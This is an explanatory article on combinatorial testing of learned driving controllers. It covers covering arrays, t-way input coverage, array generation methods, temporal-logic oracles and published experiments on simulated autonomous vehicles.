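# Combinatorial testing of learned controllers: what input coverage shows about model quality

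## What is combinatorial testing, and what changes when the controller was learned?

Combinatorial testing is a method for choosing a small set of tests for a system whose behaviour depends on many conditions. A tester lists the conditions, gives each a few settings, and builds the tests so that every pair of settings from different conditions, or every triple or larger group, occurs in at least one test. Software engineers have used the pairwise version for decades, for example to check that a program runs on many combinations of operating system, browser and database. They now also apply the method to learned controllers, which are models that control a physical or simulated system and are produced by training instead of hand-written rules. A typical example is a neural network that steers a car from camera images.

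For a vehicle, the conditions to test come from its operational design domain, or ODD. *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), from the British standards body BSI, uses the wording of the industry standard SAE J3016 to define the ODD as the set of operating conditions under which a driving system, or one feature of it, "is specifically designed to function". These conditions include restrictions on weather, place and time of day, as well as road or traffic features that must be present or absent. A UN vehicle-standards forum approved the first global rules for automated driving systems in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The draft rules required manufacturers to describe the ODD by its geographic limits, road types, speed limits, weather, lighting and surrounding traffic, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone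 for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). A manufacturer that cannot show that the vehicle is safe enough within the stated conditions may have to narrow them, according to safety guidance from the University of York.

### Nine tests for a lane-keeping network

Take a hypothetical network that reads camera images and outputs a steering angle, with the job of keeping a car in its lane. Its ODD has four *factors*, meaning conditions that vary, and each factor has three *values*, the settings that the tester will use:

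- weather: clear, rain or fog
- lighting: day, dusk or night
- curvature of the road: straight, gentle or sharp
- speed: low, medium or high

A *cell* assigns one value to every factor, such as "rain, dusk, sharp, low". The 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 cells together make up the discretised ODD. Practitioners describe real domains in the same way. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), for instance, defines an ODD as a product of factors such as speed, road friction, lighting and the kind of obstruction that hides a pedestrian. It then calls for testing all two-way or three-way combinations of the influential factors.

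A *t-way combination* is a choice of values for some *t* of the factors, so "fog at night" is a two-way combination. Four factors form six pairs (weather with lighting, weather with curvature and so on), and each pair of factors has 3 × 3 = 9 combinations of values. That gives 54 two-way combinations. In general, *k* factors with *v* values each have C(*k*, *t*) × *v*<sup>*t*</sup> combinations, where C(*k*, *t*) is the number of ways to pick *t* factors out of *k*. These nine tests contain all 54:

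| Test | Weather | Lighting | Curvature | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | clear | day | straight | low |
| 2 | clear | dusk | gentle | medium |
| 3 | clear | night | sharp | high |
| 4 | rain | day | gentle | high |
| 5 | rain | dusk | sharp | low |
| 6 | rain | night | straight | medium |
| 7 | fog | day | sharp | medium |
| 8 | fog | dusk | straight | high |
| 9 | fog | night | gentle | low |

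The reader can check any two columns. In the weather and speed columns, for example, tests 1 to 3 pair clear weather with low, medium and high speed, tests 4 to 6 pair rain with high, low and medium, and tests 7 to 9 pair fog with medium, high and low.

A table with fewer than nine rows cannot cover all 54 pairs. Each row fixes four values and therefore contains six pairs, so eight rows contain at most 48. Nine rows contain 54, so each pair occurs exactly once.

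Such a table is called a *covering array*. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US standards institute NIST, defines it as a table with one column per factor and one row per test, in which any *t* columns contain every *t*-way combination at least once. The number *t* is the array's *strength*, which is two here. *Determining Covering Array Numbers via Balanced Covering Arrays* (2025) calls the smallest possible number of rows for given *t*, *k* and *v* the covering array number. This number is at least *v*<sup>*t*</sup>, because any *t* columns have that many combinations and each row contains only one of them. The lane-keeping array has exactly this minimum of 3² = 9 rows, but most arrays have more. The NIST guide prints a strength-three array for ten on-off factors that has 13 rows, compared with a lower bound of eight and the 1,024 tests needed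 to try every combination of all ten factors.

*t-way coverage* is the share of all *t*-way combinations that a set of tests or data contains. The nine rows have a two-way coverage of 100%. Their three-way coverage is a third, because each row contains four triples and together they cover 36 of the 108 possible. Fog at night at high speed is missing because test 9 is the only test with fog at night, and the car drives slowly in it. Coverage can also be measured for tests that weren't designed around combinations. In *Assured Autonomy through Combinatorial Methods*, Kuhn (2023) takes four tests of four on-off factors and counts 19 of the 24 possible pairs, a two-way coverage of 79%. He would look for problems in the five missing pairs.

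These percentages depend on how the tester divides the conditions into factors. If the tester merges weather and lighting into a single factor, "visibility", with nine values, there are still 81 cells. But two-way coverage now requires every visibility setting with every curvature, which takes at least 27 tests, and those tests include 18 triples of weather, lighting and curvature that the nine rows lack. *M$^3$-Test* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, makes the same point about altered pictures and altered questions, where the choice of factors also determines what the array guarantees. A claim of "full two-way coverage" therefore means little without the list of factors.

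Each row of the table is an *abstract test*, which names a value for each factor. To run it, a tester needs a *concrete test*, a scenario that fits the row and specifies a particular stretch of road, fog density and starting position for the car. Many concrete tests fit each row. The tester also needs an *oracle*, a rule that decides whether the controller passed, such as "the car stays within one metre of the lane centre".

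### The interaction rule

The nine tests cover nine cells and leave 72 untested. The argument for accepting this gap is based on what NIST researchers call the interaction rule, the observation that one or two factors trigger most software failures and larger groups of factors trigger progressively fewer.

The NIST guide illustrates this with a program whose faulty code runs only when pressure is below 10 and volume is above 300. Any test that meets both conditions reaches it, whatever the other inputs are, and a strength-two array with suitable values for pressure and volume must include such a test. If no failure of a program needs more than *t* factors, covering all *t*-way combinations is in some sense equivalent to exhaustive testing. NIST's *How can testing be "effectively exhaustive"?* presents this as the central argument for the method, but adds that it still doesn't guarantee finding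 all defects.

Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, read 329 error reports from the development of a large NASA system for storing and analysing scientific data, and counted how many factors had to combine to trigger each failure. They compared the result with earlier counts for recalled medical devices, the Mozilla web browser and the Apache web server. The NIST guide later added network security products and an aircraft collision-avoidance program in which researchers had planted the errors. The table gives the cumulative percentage of failures triggered by no more than the stated number of factors.

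| Factors needed | Medical devices | Browser | Server | NASA database | Network security | Collision avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66 | 29 | 42 | 68 | 17 | not reported |
| 2 or fewer | 97 | 76 | 70 | 93 | 62 | 53 |
| 3 or fewer | 99 | 95 | 89 | 98 | 87 | 74 |
| 4 or fewer | 100 | 97 | 96 | 100 | 98 | 89 |
| 5 or fewer | 100 | 99 | 96 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 6 or fewer | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

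Six factors were enough in every case, and Kuhn's 2023 slides, which add more databases, servers and an operating system, also report no failure that needed more. Pairwise tests, which cover combinations of two factors, could reach 97% of the medical device failures but only about half of those in the collision-avoidance program, so the guide considers pairwise testing insufficient for mission-critical software.

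The counts have limitations. Only 109 of the 342 medical recalls had enough detail to tell how many conditions mattered, and some of the browser and server reports were ambiguous. Some bugs, called Mandelbugs, also depend on indirect circumstances such as the state of the surrounding system. *The Relationship Between Software Bug Type and Number of Factors Involved in Failures* (Kacker, Kuhn and Ratliff, 2016) found that Mandelbugs tend to involve more factors than ordinary bugs.

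The guide suggests that failures tend to involve few factors because programmers write simple conditions. Among 7,685 "if" and "while" expressions in aircraft software, 74% involved a single variable and 98% involved three or fewer. If a failure happens when execution takes a wrong branch, and few branches depend on many variables, then few failures will depend on many variables. This explanation is plausible for hand-written code, but it gives no reason to expect the same of a neural network, whose response to an image does not come from branches that a programmer wrote. In 2023, Kuhn still listed as a research question whether the rule holds for autonomous systems. *TestifAI* (2026), which concerns tests of deep learning systems under combined disturbances, describes the predominance of low-order interactions as an assumption of the method.

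### What training changes

In ordinary software, engineers can sometimes trace a failed test to a faulty line of code. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, considers a network that classifies pictures of cats and dogs and mistakes a cat for a dog. No engineer can locate and correct the error in the network, because its behaviour comes from many parameters whose individual meanings nobody knows. The difference from ordinary software is one of degree. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, argued that "the fault" is an imprecise idea even for conventional programs, since different programmers may fix the same failure with different changes. They preferred the term "failure region", meaning the set of inputs that fail before a given change and succeed after it. They also assumed, for simplicity,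 that a fix causes no new failures. That assumption is much harder to defend when the fix is more training, which can shift parameters that the network uses in every condition.

Learned controllers will also always fail in some cases. Wiesbrock gives the example of a classifier that errs once in 10,000 cases, which may satisfy everyone concerned. A single failed test shows that a conventional program is wrong, but for a learned controller it only confirms that failures happen, as its makers already expected, and leaves open how often and where they happen.

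The outcome of a test may also change from one run to the next. Frankl and colleagues describe the classical assumption that a program receives one input and computes one result, and that the same input always gives the same result, whatever the program did before. This assumption doesn't hold for the lane-keeping network if each row is treated as one input. Test 9 specifies fog, night, a gentle curve and low speed, but not the thickness of the fog, the wear on the lane markings or the headlights of oncoming cars. Two drives that fit the row can differ in these conditions, so one may pass and the other may fail.

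This weakens the guarantee that a covering array gives. Suppose the network leaves its lane on three out of ten foggy-night drives. The array has only one foggy-night test, so a tester who runs it once will miss the problem seven times out of ten, even though the array covers the combination. This could not happen in the pressure-and-volume program, where the combination triggers the failure every time.

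Finally, the controller's actions affect its later inputs, which engineers call a closed loop. If the network steers slightly too far left, the next camera image shows the road from a slightly different position, perhaps one that was rare in the training data, and the next steering error may be larger. To fit such systems into classical combinatorial testing, Frankl and colleagues suggest treating the whole sequence of inputs, from a standard starting state, as one test. For the lane keeper, one test is then an entire drive, but the four factors describe only the drive's setting, not the thousands of images within it. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo warned in 2004 that combinatorial testing may be less effective for real-time software and for software that depends on sequences of events, and a lane keeper is both. Engineers have still used it in closed-loop simulation. For example, NIST's *Autonomous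 Systems* page lists a 2018 framework by Tuncali and colleagues that uses covering arrays to find problematic scenarios for a simulated car with neural networks on board.

### From covering code to covering inputs

Testers of conventional software usually judge their thoroughness by how fully the tests exercise the code. The simplest measure is the share of lines that the tests execute. Life-critical aviation software must meet a far stricter criterion, which requires tests to show that each condition within each decision can change the outcome by itself. According to NIST, meeting this criterion typically takes 85% to 90% or more of the software development budget.

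Measures of this kind provide almost no information about a neural network. The code that runs a network mostly multiplies and adds numbers, and training changes the numbers but not the code. *DeepXplore* (2017) found that ten randomly picked inputs executed 100% of the code lines for every network in the study, including three driving networks. The same ten inputs activated only 2.5%, 3.1% and 3.9% of the neurons in those three.

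*DeepXplore* proposed the share of activated neurons, or neuron coverage, as a better measure, and other researchers refined it. It distinguishes between sets of tests that score the same on line coverage, but later evidence casts doubt on whether a high score means that the tests are good at exposing failures. *M$^3$-Test* cites an evaluation in which higher neuron coverage did not necessarily mean more effective defect detection, and NIST considers it far from clear that the measure is significantly related to correctness or safety.

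Even if neither the code nor the neurons show what a set of tests has exercised, a tester can still record which input conditions the tests contained, and t-way coverage already provides a way to do this. NIST suggests that input-space coverage may be the only way to judge whether tests of an autonomous system are adequate. The argument for input coverage rests mostly on ruling out the alternatives. It does not show that tests with high input coverage find more failures, and *M$^3$-Test* scores its test suites by the failures they expose, not by input coverage alone.

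Factors are also hard to count on a road. NIST's page describes a fatal crash in which a car in autonomous mode hit a white truck against a bright sky, and lists four factors: the truck's colour, the sky, the truck's height and its angle to the car. Kuhn's slides describe what appears to be the same crash but list only two, the white truck and the bright sky. In a program, the condition in the code determines how many variables matter, whereas the number of factors in a crash depends on who describes the scene. The array strength needed to include that combination of factors therefore depends on the description too.

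### Finding failures and measuring quality

Frankl and colleagues distinguish two goals of testing, and the distinction matters more for learned controllers than for the programs they had in mind. In what they call debug testing, the goal is to find failures so that engineers can remove their causes. The tester picks the inputs most likely to cause failures and can ignore how often those inputs occur in practice. The other goal is to assess how reliable the system is. For this, the tester draws inputs at random from the *operational profile*, the frequencies with which conditions occur in actual use. The tester can then estimate a *failure rate*, the probability that the system fails a test drawn from a stated distribution of conditions. Comparing two controllers falls under the second goal because it means comparing their failure rates.

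According to an analysis by Frankl and colleagues, the testing technique that finds the most failures can leave a program less reliable than another technique would, if the failures it finds rarely occur in use.

Covering arrays come from the first tradition. Wiesbrock objects that the results of combinatorial tests are not valid for AI systems without statistical information about the target environment. The objection is right about measurement, because the nine rows give foggy nights as much weight as foggy days, however common each is on real roads. It goes too far if it means that the tests are useless. If a lane keeper leaves the road on a foggy night, its makers can collect more images of foggy nights or take foggy nights out of the ODD, even if they cannot say how common the failure is.

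Suppose one lane-keeping network fails one of the nine tests and another fails two. An engineer now has three failures to investigate but has learned very little about which network is better, because a second run with different concrete drives could easily reverse the order. The array is attractive because it needs only nine tests, but estimating a failure rate precisely takes many.

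## How is an operating domain turned into tests for a controller?

The nine tests for the lane-keeping network came from four factors with three values each. Choosing the factors and values is the tester's first step, and it takes more judgement than the later ones. The tester picks factors from the ODD, divides continuous ones such as speed into ranges, and lists the combinations that cannot occur. A program then generates the array. The tester turns each row into a simulator scenario, runs the controller through it, and applies the oracle to the recording.

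### Choosing factors, values and constraints

A tester can take the factors from a published list of conditions. *A Dependency-based Combinatorial Approach for Reducing Effort for Scenario-based Safety Analysis* (Madala, Do and Avalos-Gonzalez, 2021) uses a table from ISO 21448, an industry standard on hazards caused by the design of a vehicle's functions rather than by broken parts. The table has twelve factors, including climate with eight values, time of day with four and road shape with sixteen. The twelve factors give about 170 billion combinations, but a pairwise array covers every pair of values in 266 tests.

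The ISO table also puts values that can occur together under the same factor, which is an easy mistake to make. "Curve" and "pothole" are both road shapes, and "fog" and "wind" are both climates. The values of a factor should exclude one another, because each test contains only one of them. No array built from this table can therefore contain a pothole in a curve, however high its strength. A tester who wants that combination has to split road shape into two factors, such as curvature and surface.

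The tester must also choose the strength. Madala and colleagues set it to the largest number of factors that depend on one another. In their small example, weather affects the state of the road but neither affects the time of day, so they use strength two. This choice is questionable because the interaction rule concerns how many factors must combine to make the system fail, not whether the factors influence each other. For example, a camera may fail only when it is both night and foggy, even though night does not cause fog.

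Dependence between conditions matters more for *constraints*, the rules that exclude impossible combinations. If speed limits rule out high speed on sharp curves, test 3 of the lane-keeping array (clear, night, sharp, high) can no longer run. Deleting it also removes five valid pairs that no other row contains, such as clear weather at night. Two new tests restore them: "clear, night, sharp, medium" and "clear, night, gentle, high". The array now has ten rows, although it has one fewer pair to cover.

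No other arrangement would bring the total back to nine rows. In nine rows, each of the nine pairs of weather and speed would occur exactly once, so each speed would have three rows. By the same argument, so would each curvature. The three straight rows would have to include each speed once, and so would the three gentle-curve rows. The one remaining high-speed row would then have to be on a sharp curve.

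Constraints can also make an array smaller. *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* (Serra, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three on-off switches, no two of which may be off together. Three tests, each with a different switch off, cover every permitted pair of settings. Without the constraint, covering every pair takes four tests.

For on-off factors without constraints, a formula gives the size of the smallest pairwise array. When some pairs are forbidden, finding the smallest array is NP-hard, so no known method solves all large cases quickly. Serra and colleagues tried an exact method and a faster heuristic on 300 random problems with 10 to 50 on-off factors and 1 to 80 forbidden pairs. Up to ten forbidden pairs generally raised the minimum number of tests, while twenty or more raised it in some problems and lowered it in others. The heuristic matched the exact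 method on every problem that the exact method finished within 30 minutes, and it solved more than twice as many problems.

Serra and colleagues' preliminary check proved 76 of the 300 problems infeasible, yet ACTS, a widely used generator, returned an array for each of them. Testers should therefore check that their constraints are consistent before trusting the output. The study covers only on-off factors and pairwise coverage. Most factors in a driving domain have more than two values, so testers there still depend on heuristics that don't guarantee the smallest array.

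### Adding one factor at a time

*An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) lists ACTS, AETG, PICT and CASA among the available generators. ACTS uses the in-parameter-order method (IPOG), which starts with every combination of the first *t* factors and then adds the other factors one by one.

For the lane keeper at strength two, IPOG can start with the nine combinations of weather and lighting. It then adds curvature row by row, choosing the value that produces the most new pairs. The first three rows have clear weather, so they receive three different curvatures. The fourth row, rain in daylight, gets "gentle" because daylight has already occurred with "straight".

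In the fifth row, rain at dusk, "straight" and "sharp" tie because each would add two new pairs. The table shows what follows each choice, assuming the program breaks later ties by taking the first value on its list.

| Row | Weather and lighting | Curvature, if the tie goes to "straight" | Curvature, if the tie goes to "sharp" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | clear, day | straight | straight |
| 2 | clear, dusk | gentle | gentle |
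| 3 | clear, night | sharp | sharp |
| 4 | rain, day | gentle | gentle |
| 5 | rain, dusk | **straight** | **sharp** |
| 6 | rain, night | straight | straight |
| 7 | fog, day | sharp | sharp |
| 8 | fog, dusk | straight | straight |
| 9 | fog, night | gentle | gentle |
| 10 | rain, dusk | sharp | (no row needed) |

If the tie goes to "straight", the nine rows lack two pairs, rain with a sharp curve and dusk with a sharp curve. IPOG fills such gaps with extra rows, and one is enough here. If the tie goes to "sharp", the nine rows cover every pair and match the first three columns of the original array. The program would then add the speed column in the same way. IPOG is fast because it does not revisit earlier choices, but for the same reason it can miss the smallest array.

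### Adding one test at a time

The alternative is to build the array one complete test at a time, always choosing the test that adds the most new combinations. *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka, 2018) formulates this choice as a 0-1 integer program, an optimisation problem in which every unknown is zero or one.

Each value of each factor has an unknown that equals 1 if the new test uses that value, and the unknowns of one factor must add up to 1. Each pair that is still missing has its own unknown *p*. If *a* and *b* are the unknowns of its two values, the program requires

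0 ≤ *a* + *b* − 2*p* ≤ 1.

If the test uses both values, *a* + *b* is 2 and *p* has to be 1; otherwise *p* has to be 0. A solver then searches for the test with the largest sum of the *p*'s. Constraints are easy to add. To forbid a left turn on a straight road, for example, the tester requires the unknowns for "left turn" and "straight road" to sum to at most 1.

*ComOpT* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) uses this method in a testing tool for driving software and illustrates it with three factors: weather (sunny, rainy or cloudy), road (straight or T-junction) and manoeuvre (drive straight, turn left or make a U-turn). Excluding left turns on straight roads leaves 20 possible pairs of values. If the first test is driving straight on a straight road in sunshine, the solver's next test is a U-turn at a T-junction in rain, which adds three new pairs.

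The next test, a left turn at a T-junction under cloud, adds three more pairs, and so does the one after it, a U-turn on a straight road under cloud. Four tests now contain 12 of the 20 pairs. No further test can add more than two, and the complete array needs at least nine tests, because weather and manoeuvre alone form nine pairs. With this method, a poor choice between tied tests can also make the array larger. If the fifth test is driving straight at a T-junction in sunshine, it adds two pairs but repeats a combination of weather and manoeuvre, and the array will need ten tests.

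With this approach, the first tests cover many combinations, which helps when simulations need a lot of computing time and the tester may have to stop early. A tester with an IPOG array can get some of the same benefit by reordering the finished rows. The integer program can also start from existing tests or images and specify only what is missing.

Cheng and colleagues used it this way for a network that detects cars ahead in camera images. They chose six factors: weather, the shape of the lane, the number of lanes, the car's own lane, whether there was a car ahead, and whether there was an oncoming car. They started with five randomly captured images and used the program to specify six more, which a simulator rendered. The eleven images contained 69 of the 70 pairs, all except a car in the second lane of a one-lane road, which cannot occur.

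Their measure, *projection coverage*, extends t-way coverage with weights. An expert gives each value a weight, and a pair needs as many images as the product of its two weights. If fog has weight 2 and night has weight 3, full coverage takes six images of foggy nights. A tester can therefore require more data for important conditions, although the expert's weights may not match how often the conditions occur. The experiment showed that the program could complete the coverage of a small set of images, but it did not measure whether the six new images exposed any errors in the detector.

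### From a row to a verdict

To turn each row into a drive, ComOpT first searches a digital map. For a row that contains a T-junction, it looks for a place where three roads meet at roughly 180, 90 and 90 degrees. It then places the car on a road from which the manoeuvre is possible, sets a destination and adds other vehicles and pedestrians. It translates "cloudy" into a cloud setting between 0.3 and 1.0 and a fog setting between 0 and 0.3, usually choosing each value at random from its range.

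The controller then drives through the scenario in closed loop, with the simulator supplying its sensor readings and moving the car according to its commands. This produces a *trace*, a record of positions and speeds over time, which the oracle turns into a verdict. ComOpT checks for collisions, near misses, abrupt braking or acceleration, sideways jerks, departures from the route and ignored traffic signals.

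*Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues, 2018) presents Sim-ATAV, a framework that uses *signal temporal logic* to express requirements. This formal language describes quantities that change over time, with operators such as "always" (□) and "eventually" (◇). The lane keeper's requirement, that the car always stays within one metre of the lane centre, is written □(|*d*| < 1), where *d* is the distance from the centre in metres.

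The language can also express deadlines. Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues (2019), in *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components*, require a sensor to detect a visible object within a time *t*₁. With *W* for "the object is visible to the sensor" and *D* for "the sensor detects it", the requirement is

□((*W* ∧ ¬*D*) → ◇<sub>[0,*t*₁]</sub>(*D* ∨ ¬*W*)).

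In words, whenever an object is visible but undetected, the sensor must detect it within *t*₁ unless the object disappears from view first. Other requirements in the paper forbid collisions, long-lasting errors in an object's estimated position, collisions shortly after a sensor error, and needless or repeated hard braking.

Temporal logic also gives each trace a *robustness* value, which is positive if the trace meets the requirement and negative if it violates it. Its size measures how far the trace is from the boundary between passing and failing. For the lane keeper, the robustness is one metre minus the largest distance from the centre during the drive. A drive that strays by 0.4 metres scores 0.6, one that strays by 0.95 metres scores 0.05, and one that strays by 1.2 metres scores −0.2. The first two drives both pass, but the second suggests that a failure is close, which a search program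 can use.

A precise requirement can still be the wrong one. Tuncali and colleagues warn that "never collide" is too strict if the search also controls the other road users, because the search will then find collisions that no driver could avoid. They suggest applying the requirement only to stationary objects, or adding assumptions about when the car should be able to avoid a crash.

### What the method found in driving software

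In the 2018 Sim-ATAV experiment, a car drove down a one-way street between parked vehicles while a pedestrian stepped out, crossed most of the road and turned back. A neural network detected objects in the camera image, and a simple hand-written program decided when to brake and steer, so only part of the controller was learned. The scenario had 16 factors: the colours and models of five vehicles, the colours of the pedestrian's shirt and trousers, fog, two starting positions and the pedestrian's speed. Tuncali and colleagues reduced the last three, which were continuous, to four values each. The factors then had about 31 billion possible combinations, and a pairwise array of 47 tests covered all 2,562 pairs of values.

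Collisions were easy to produce in this scenario, so the researchers looked for harder-to-find boundary cases, in which the car barely touched or barely missed an obstacle. They compared three strategies, running 20 trials of 200 simulations for each. The first chose all 16 factors at random. The other two ran the 47 array tests, kept the discrete values of the rows closest to the boundary, and used the remaining 153 simulations to vary only the continuous factors. The second strategy varied these factors at random, while the third used simulated annealing, a search method that mostly moves towards better results but sometimes accepts worse ones. On average, the array with annealing came closest to the boundary, followed by the array with random variation and then pure random testing.

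The comparison supports the two-stage search more than the covering array. No trial replaced the array with 47 random tests and kept the same second stage, so the advantage may come from concentrating on promising cases rather than from covering every pair.

The 2019 experiment shows more clearly what each stage contributed. The scenario again had a pedestrian crossing in front of the car. The array covered all triples of the four factors the researchers considered most critical, such as the speeds of the car and the pedestrian, and all pairs of the rest, which took 195 tests. Of these, 67 violated the no-collision requirement, 65 the detection deadline and 67 the rule against collisions shortly after a sensor error. Annealing, with up to 300 further simulations per requirement, found 5, 8 and 12 more violations respectively, so the array found most of the violations. The researchers had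 deliberately made the scenario difficult, so the failure rate of about a third for each requirement is not an estimate of how often the car would fail in traffic.

Li and colleagues applied ComOpT to Apollo 6.0, Baidu's driving software, on a simulated map of part of San Francisco. ComOpT tests planning and control. The simulator supplied the positions of objects, so these tests did not cover errors in reading camera images. Li and colleagues generated 15 abstract tests and made three concrete tests from each. ComOpT then varied the concrete tests by adding vehicles. It used the car's earlier path to place another vehicle so that the two would reach the same point at nearly the same time, then adjusted the starting distance until they came close.

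| Scenarios | Run | With any problem | With a collision or near miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made directly from the array | 45 | 39 | 5 |
| Varied by adding vehicles | 273 | 243 | 130 |

Apollo failed to make simple right turns because it did not change lanes first. It also followed other vehicles too closely, often alternated between accelerating and braking even where there was no traffic signal, and ran red lights when it still had room to stop. The dangerous cases came mostly from the added vehicles. Some problems came from differences between the simulator's map and Apollo's own, so the test set-up was partly at fault. ComOpT won first place among more than 110 teams in a 2021 testing competition. But 39 of the 45 scenarios revealed a problem, so almost any varied set of scenarios would have revealed some, and the result is weak evidence about the value of pairwise coverage.

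Madala and colleagues did compare a pairwise array with exhaustive testing. In their simulation, a vehicle cut in front of a car with lane keeping and cruise control. Five factors gave 640 cells, and a pairwise array needed 80 tests. The researchers ran each set ten times, because the simulator placed some vehicles at random. On average the full set reported 63 collisions and the array 10, and both pointed to the same two causes, starting distances of 800 and 1,000. (The full set should have reported 80 collisions, but the simulator filed 17 under another category because of another vehicle's hard braking.)

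The crashes happened at those two distances whatever the other factors were, so sixteen tests, one for each distance, would have found both causes. The experiment therefore did not test whether the array finds failures that need a combination of factors. At a distance of 900 the car narrowly avoided crashing, so a tester who started at 500 and went up in steps of 200 would have missed both causes.

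### Tracing a failure to its cause

When several factors together cause a failure, the tester needs a way to identify them. Suppose test 9 of the lane-keeping array (fog, night, gentle, low) fails and the other eight pass. If a passing test rules out every combination in its row, then fog alone cannot be the cause, because tests 7 and 8 also had fog. The same reasoning rules out night, gentle curves and low speed individually. But all six pairs in test 9 remain possible causes, because an array this small has no other row that contains any of them.

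The tester can narrow the suspects down by changing one factor of the failed test at a time:

- clear, night, gentle, low: passes, so the failure needs fog
- fog, day, gentle, low: passes, so the failure needs night
- fog, night, straight, low: fails, so the gentle curve is irrelevant
- fog, night, gentle, medium: fails, so low speed is irrelevant

Four extra tests identify fog at night as the cause. The method assumes that the same test always gives the same result and that the new values do not cause failures of their own.

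Kampel, Wagner and colleagues (2023), in *Applying CT-FLA for AEB Function Testing*, applied combinatorial fault localisation to automatic emergency braking in a virtual test environment to find the parameter settings that lead to critical driving situations. The paper is a feasibility study, and its first results were favourable.

*BayesFLo* (2024) uses such an analysis to rank the possible causes of a failure in another emergency-braking example. When the car is moving fast and the road surface is highly reflective, the braking system fails to detect a child who runs into the road. An older method, BEN, ranks suspicious combinations but does not make clear which ones an engineer can safely ignore. *BayesFLo* gives each combination a probability of being the cause. Without prior knowledge, it ranked two pairs equally at the top, and adding knowledge about driving put the true cause first.

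The elimination procedure is unreliable when failures are intermittent. If test 9 was one of the three in ten foggy-night drives on which the network leaves its lane, the two follow-up tests that keep fog and night should both fail. But each fails with a probability of only 0.3, so both fail in only 9% of cases. In the other 91%, the tester wrongly concludes that the curve, the speed or both are part of the cause. Running each of these two tests nine times reduces its chance of showing no failure to about 4%, since 0.7⁹ ≈ 0.04. Nine runs for each of the four follow-up tests make 36 drives to explain one failure in an array of nine tests.

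Other controllers have this problem too. *Simulations on Consumer Tests* (2015) reports more than 2,700 simulated tests of an emergency-braking algorithm, including repeats. The system acted at different moments even with the same initial values, because the researchers applied small variations that the official test procedure allows. A simulator that replays a drive exactly removes only part of the difficulty, because replacing a gentle curve with a straight road still requires a different stretch of road. That stretch may also have different lane markings and shadows, and a learned controller may react to those.

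The new value can also cause a failure of its own. Tuncali and colleagues tested their object-detection network on scenes that differed only in the colour and model of a car and the colour of a pedestrian's trousers. With a blue car and blue trousers, the network detected both the car and the pedestrian. When both were white, it missed the car. When they changed the car's model and kept the colours, it detected the car but missed the pedestrian. A tester who recorded only that the network had missed something would have concluded that the car's model was irrelevant, even though it determined whether the network missed the car or the pedestrian.

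## How does the size of the operating domain affect what the tests cover?

The lane keeper's ODD has only 81 cells, while realistic descriptions of an ODD have millions or even trillions. The number of tests in a covering array grows far more slowly than the number of cells. The method therefore remains practical in large domains, but the tests include a smaller share of the cells as the domain grows.

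### How fast the numbers grow

A domain of *k* factors with *v* values each has *v*<sup>*k*</sup> cells, so each new factor multiplies the number of cells by *v*. The number of *t*-way combinations, C(*k*, *t*) × *v*<sup>*t*</sup>, grows more slowly. Doubling the number of factors roughly quadruples the number of two-way combinations. The smallest covering array has at least *v*<sup>*t*</sup> tests, and for fixed *t* and *v* its size grows only with the logarithm of *k*. *Upper bounds on the size of covering arrays* (Sarkar and Colbourn, 2016) outlines the reasons.

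The array cannot grow more slowly than this because no two of its columns can be identical. If the weather and lighting columns were identical, the first weather value would occur only with the first lighting value, and the other pairs would be missing. An array with *N* rows can have at most *v*<sup>*N*</sup> different columns, so an array with *k* columns needs at least log<sub>*v*</sub> *k* rows.

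To see why it need not grow faster, imagine filling a table of *N* rows at random. Each row misses a given *t*-way combination with probability 1 − 1/*v*<sup>*t*</sup>, so the expected number of missing combinations is

C(*k*, *t*) × *v*<sup>*t*</sup> × (1 − 1/*v*<sup>*t*</sup>)<sup>*N*</sup>.

If the average number of missing combinations is below one, at least one such table must have none missing. Each extra row cuts the average by the same percentage, so a few more rows make up for many more factors.

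Serra and colleagues quote a formula for the exact minimum number of tests needed to cover pairs of on-off factors. *N* tests are enough for up to C(*N* − 1, ⌈*N*/2⌉) factors, where ⌈*N*/2⌉ is half of *N*, rounded up. Six tests therefore cover ten factors, ten tests cover 126, and 14 tests cover more than 1,000.

Mathematicians know few other minimum sizes. *Determining Covering Array Numbers via Balanced Covering Arrays* proved only in 2025 that 17 to 20 on-off factors need exactly 18 tests at strength three, using a computation that ran for almost 512 days. Testers therefore look up the smallest arrays found so far. Their main reference was an online collection by the mathematician Charles Colbourn, which went offline in 2025. Grömping (2026), in *Implementing uniform covering arrays based on the Colbourn tables*, points to archived copies and notes that they list the arrays' sizes but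 not the arrays themselves.

### A small domain and a large one

Suppose the tester adds snow as a fourth weather value for the lane keeper, gives each of the other three factors a fourth value, and adds six more four-valued factors, such as traffic density and wear on the lane markings. The domain now has 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 cells. The table compares it with the original domain, using array sizes from *Covering and radius-covering arrays* (Colbourn, Kéri and colleagues, 2010).

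| Domain | Strength | Combinations to cover | Lower bound (*v*<sup>*t*</sup>) | Smallest known array | Share of cells tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 factors, 3 values | 2 | 54 | 9 | 9 | 11% |
| | 3 | 108 | 27 | 27 | 33% |
| | 4 | 81 | 81 | 81 | 100% |
| 10 factors, 4 values | 2 | 720 | 16 | 24 | 0.002% |
| | 3 | 7,680 | 64 | 112 | 0.01% |
| | 4 | 53,760 | 256 | 508 | 0.05% |

The sizes for the large domain are the smallest known in 2010, but they are not proven minimums. For pairs, Colbourn and colleagues could show only that the minimum is between 19 and 24.

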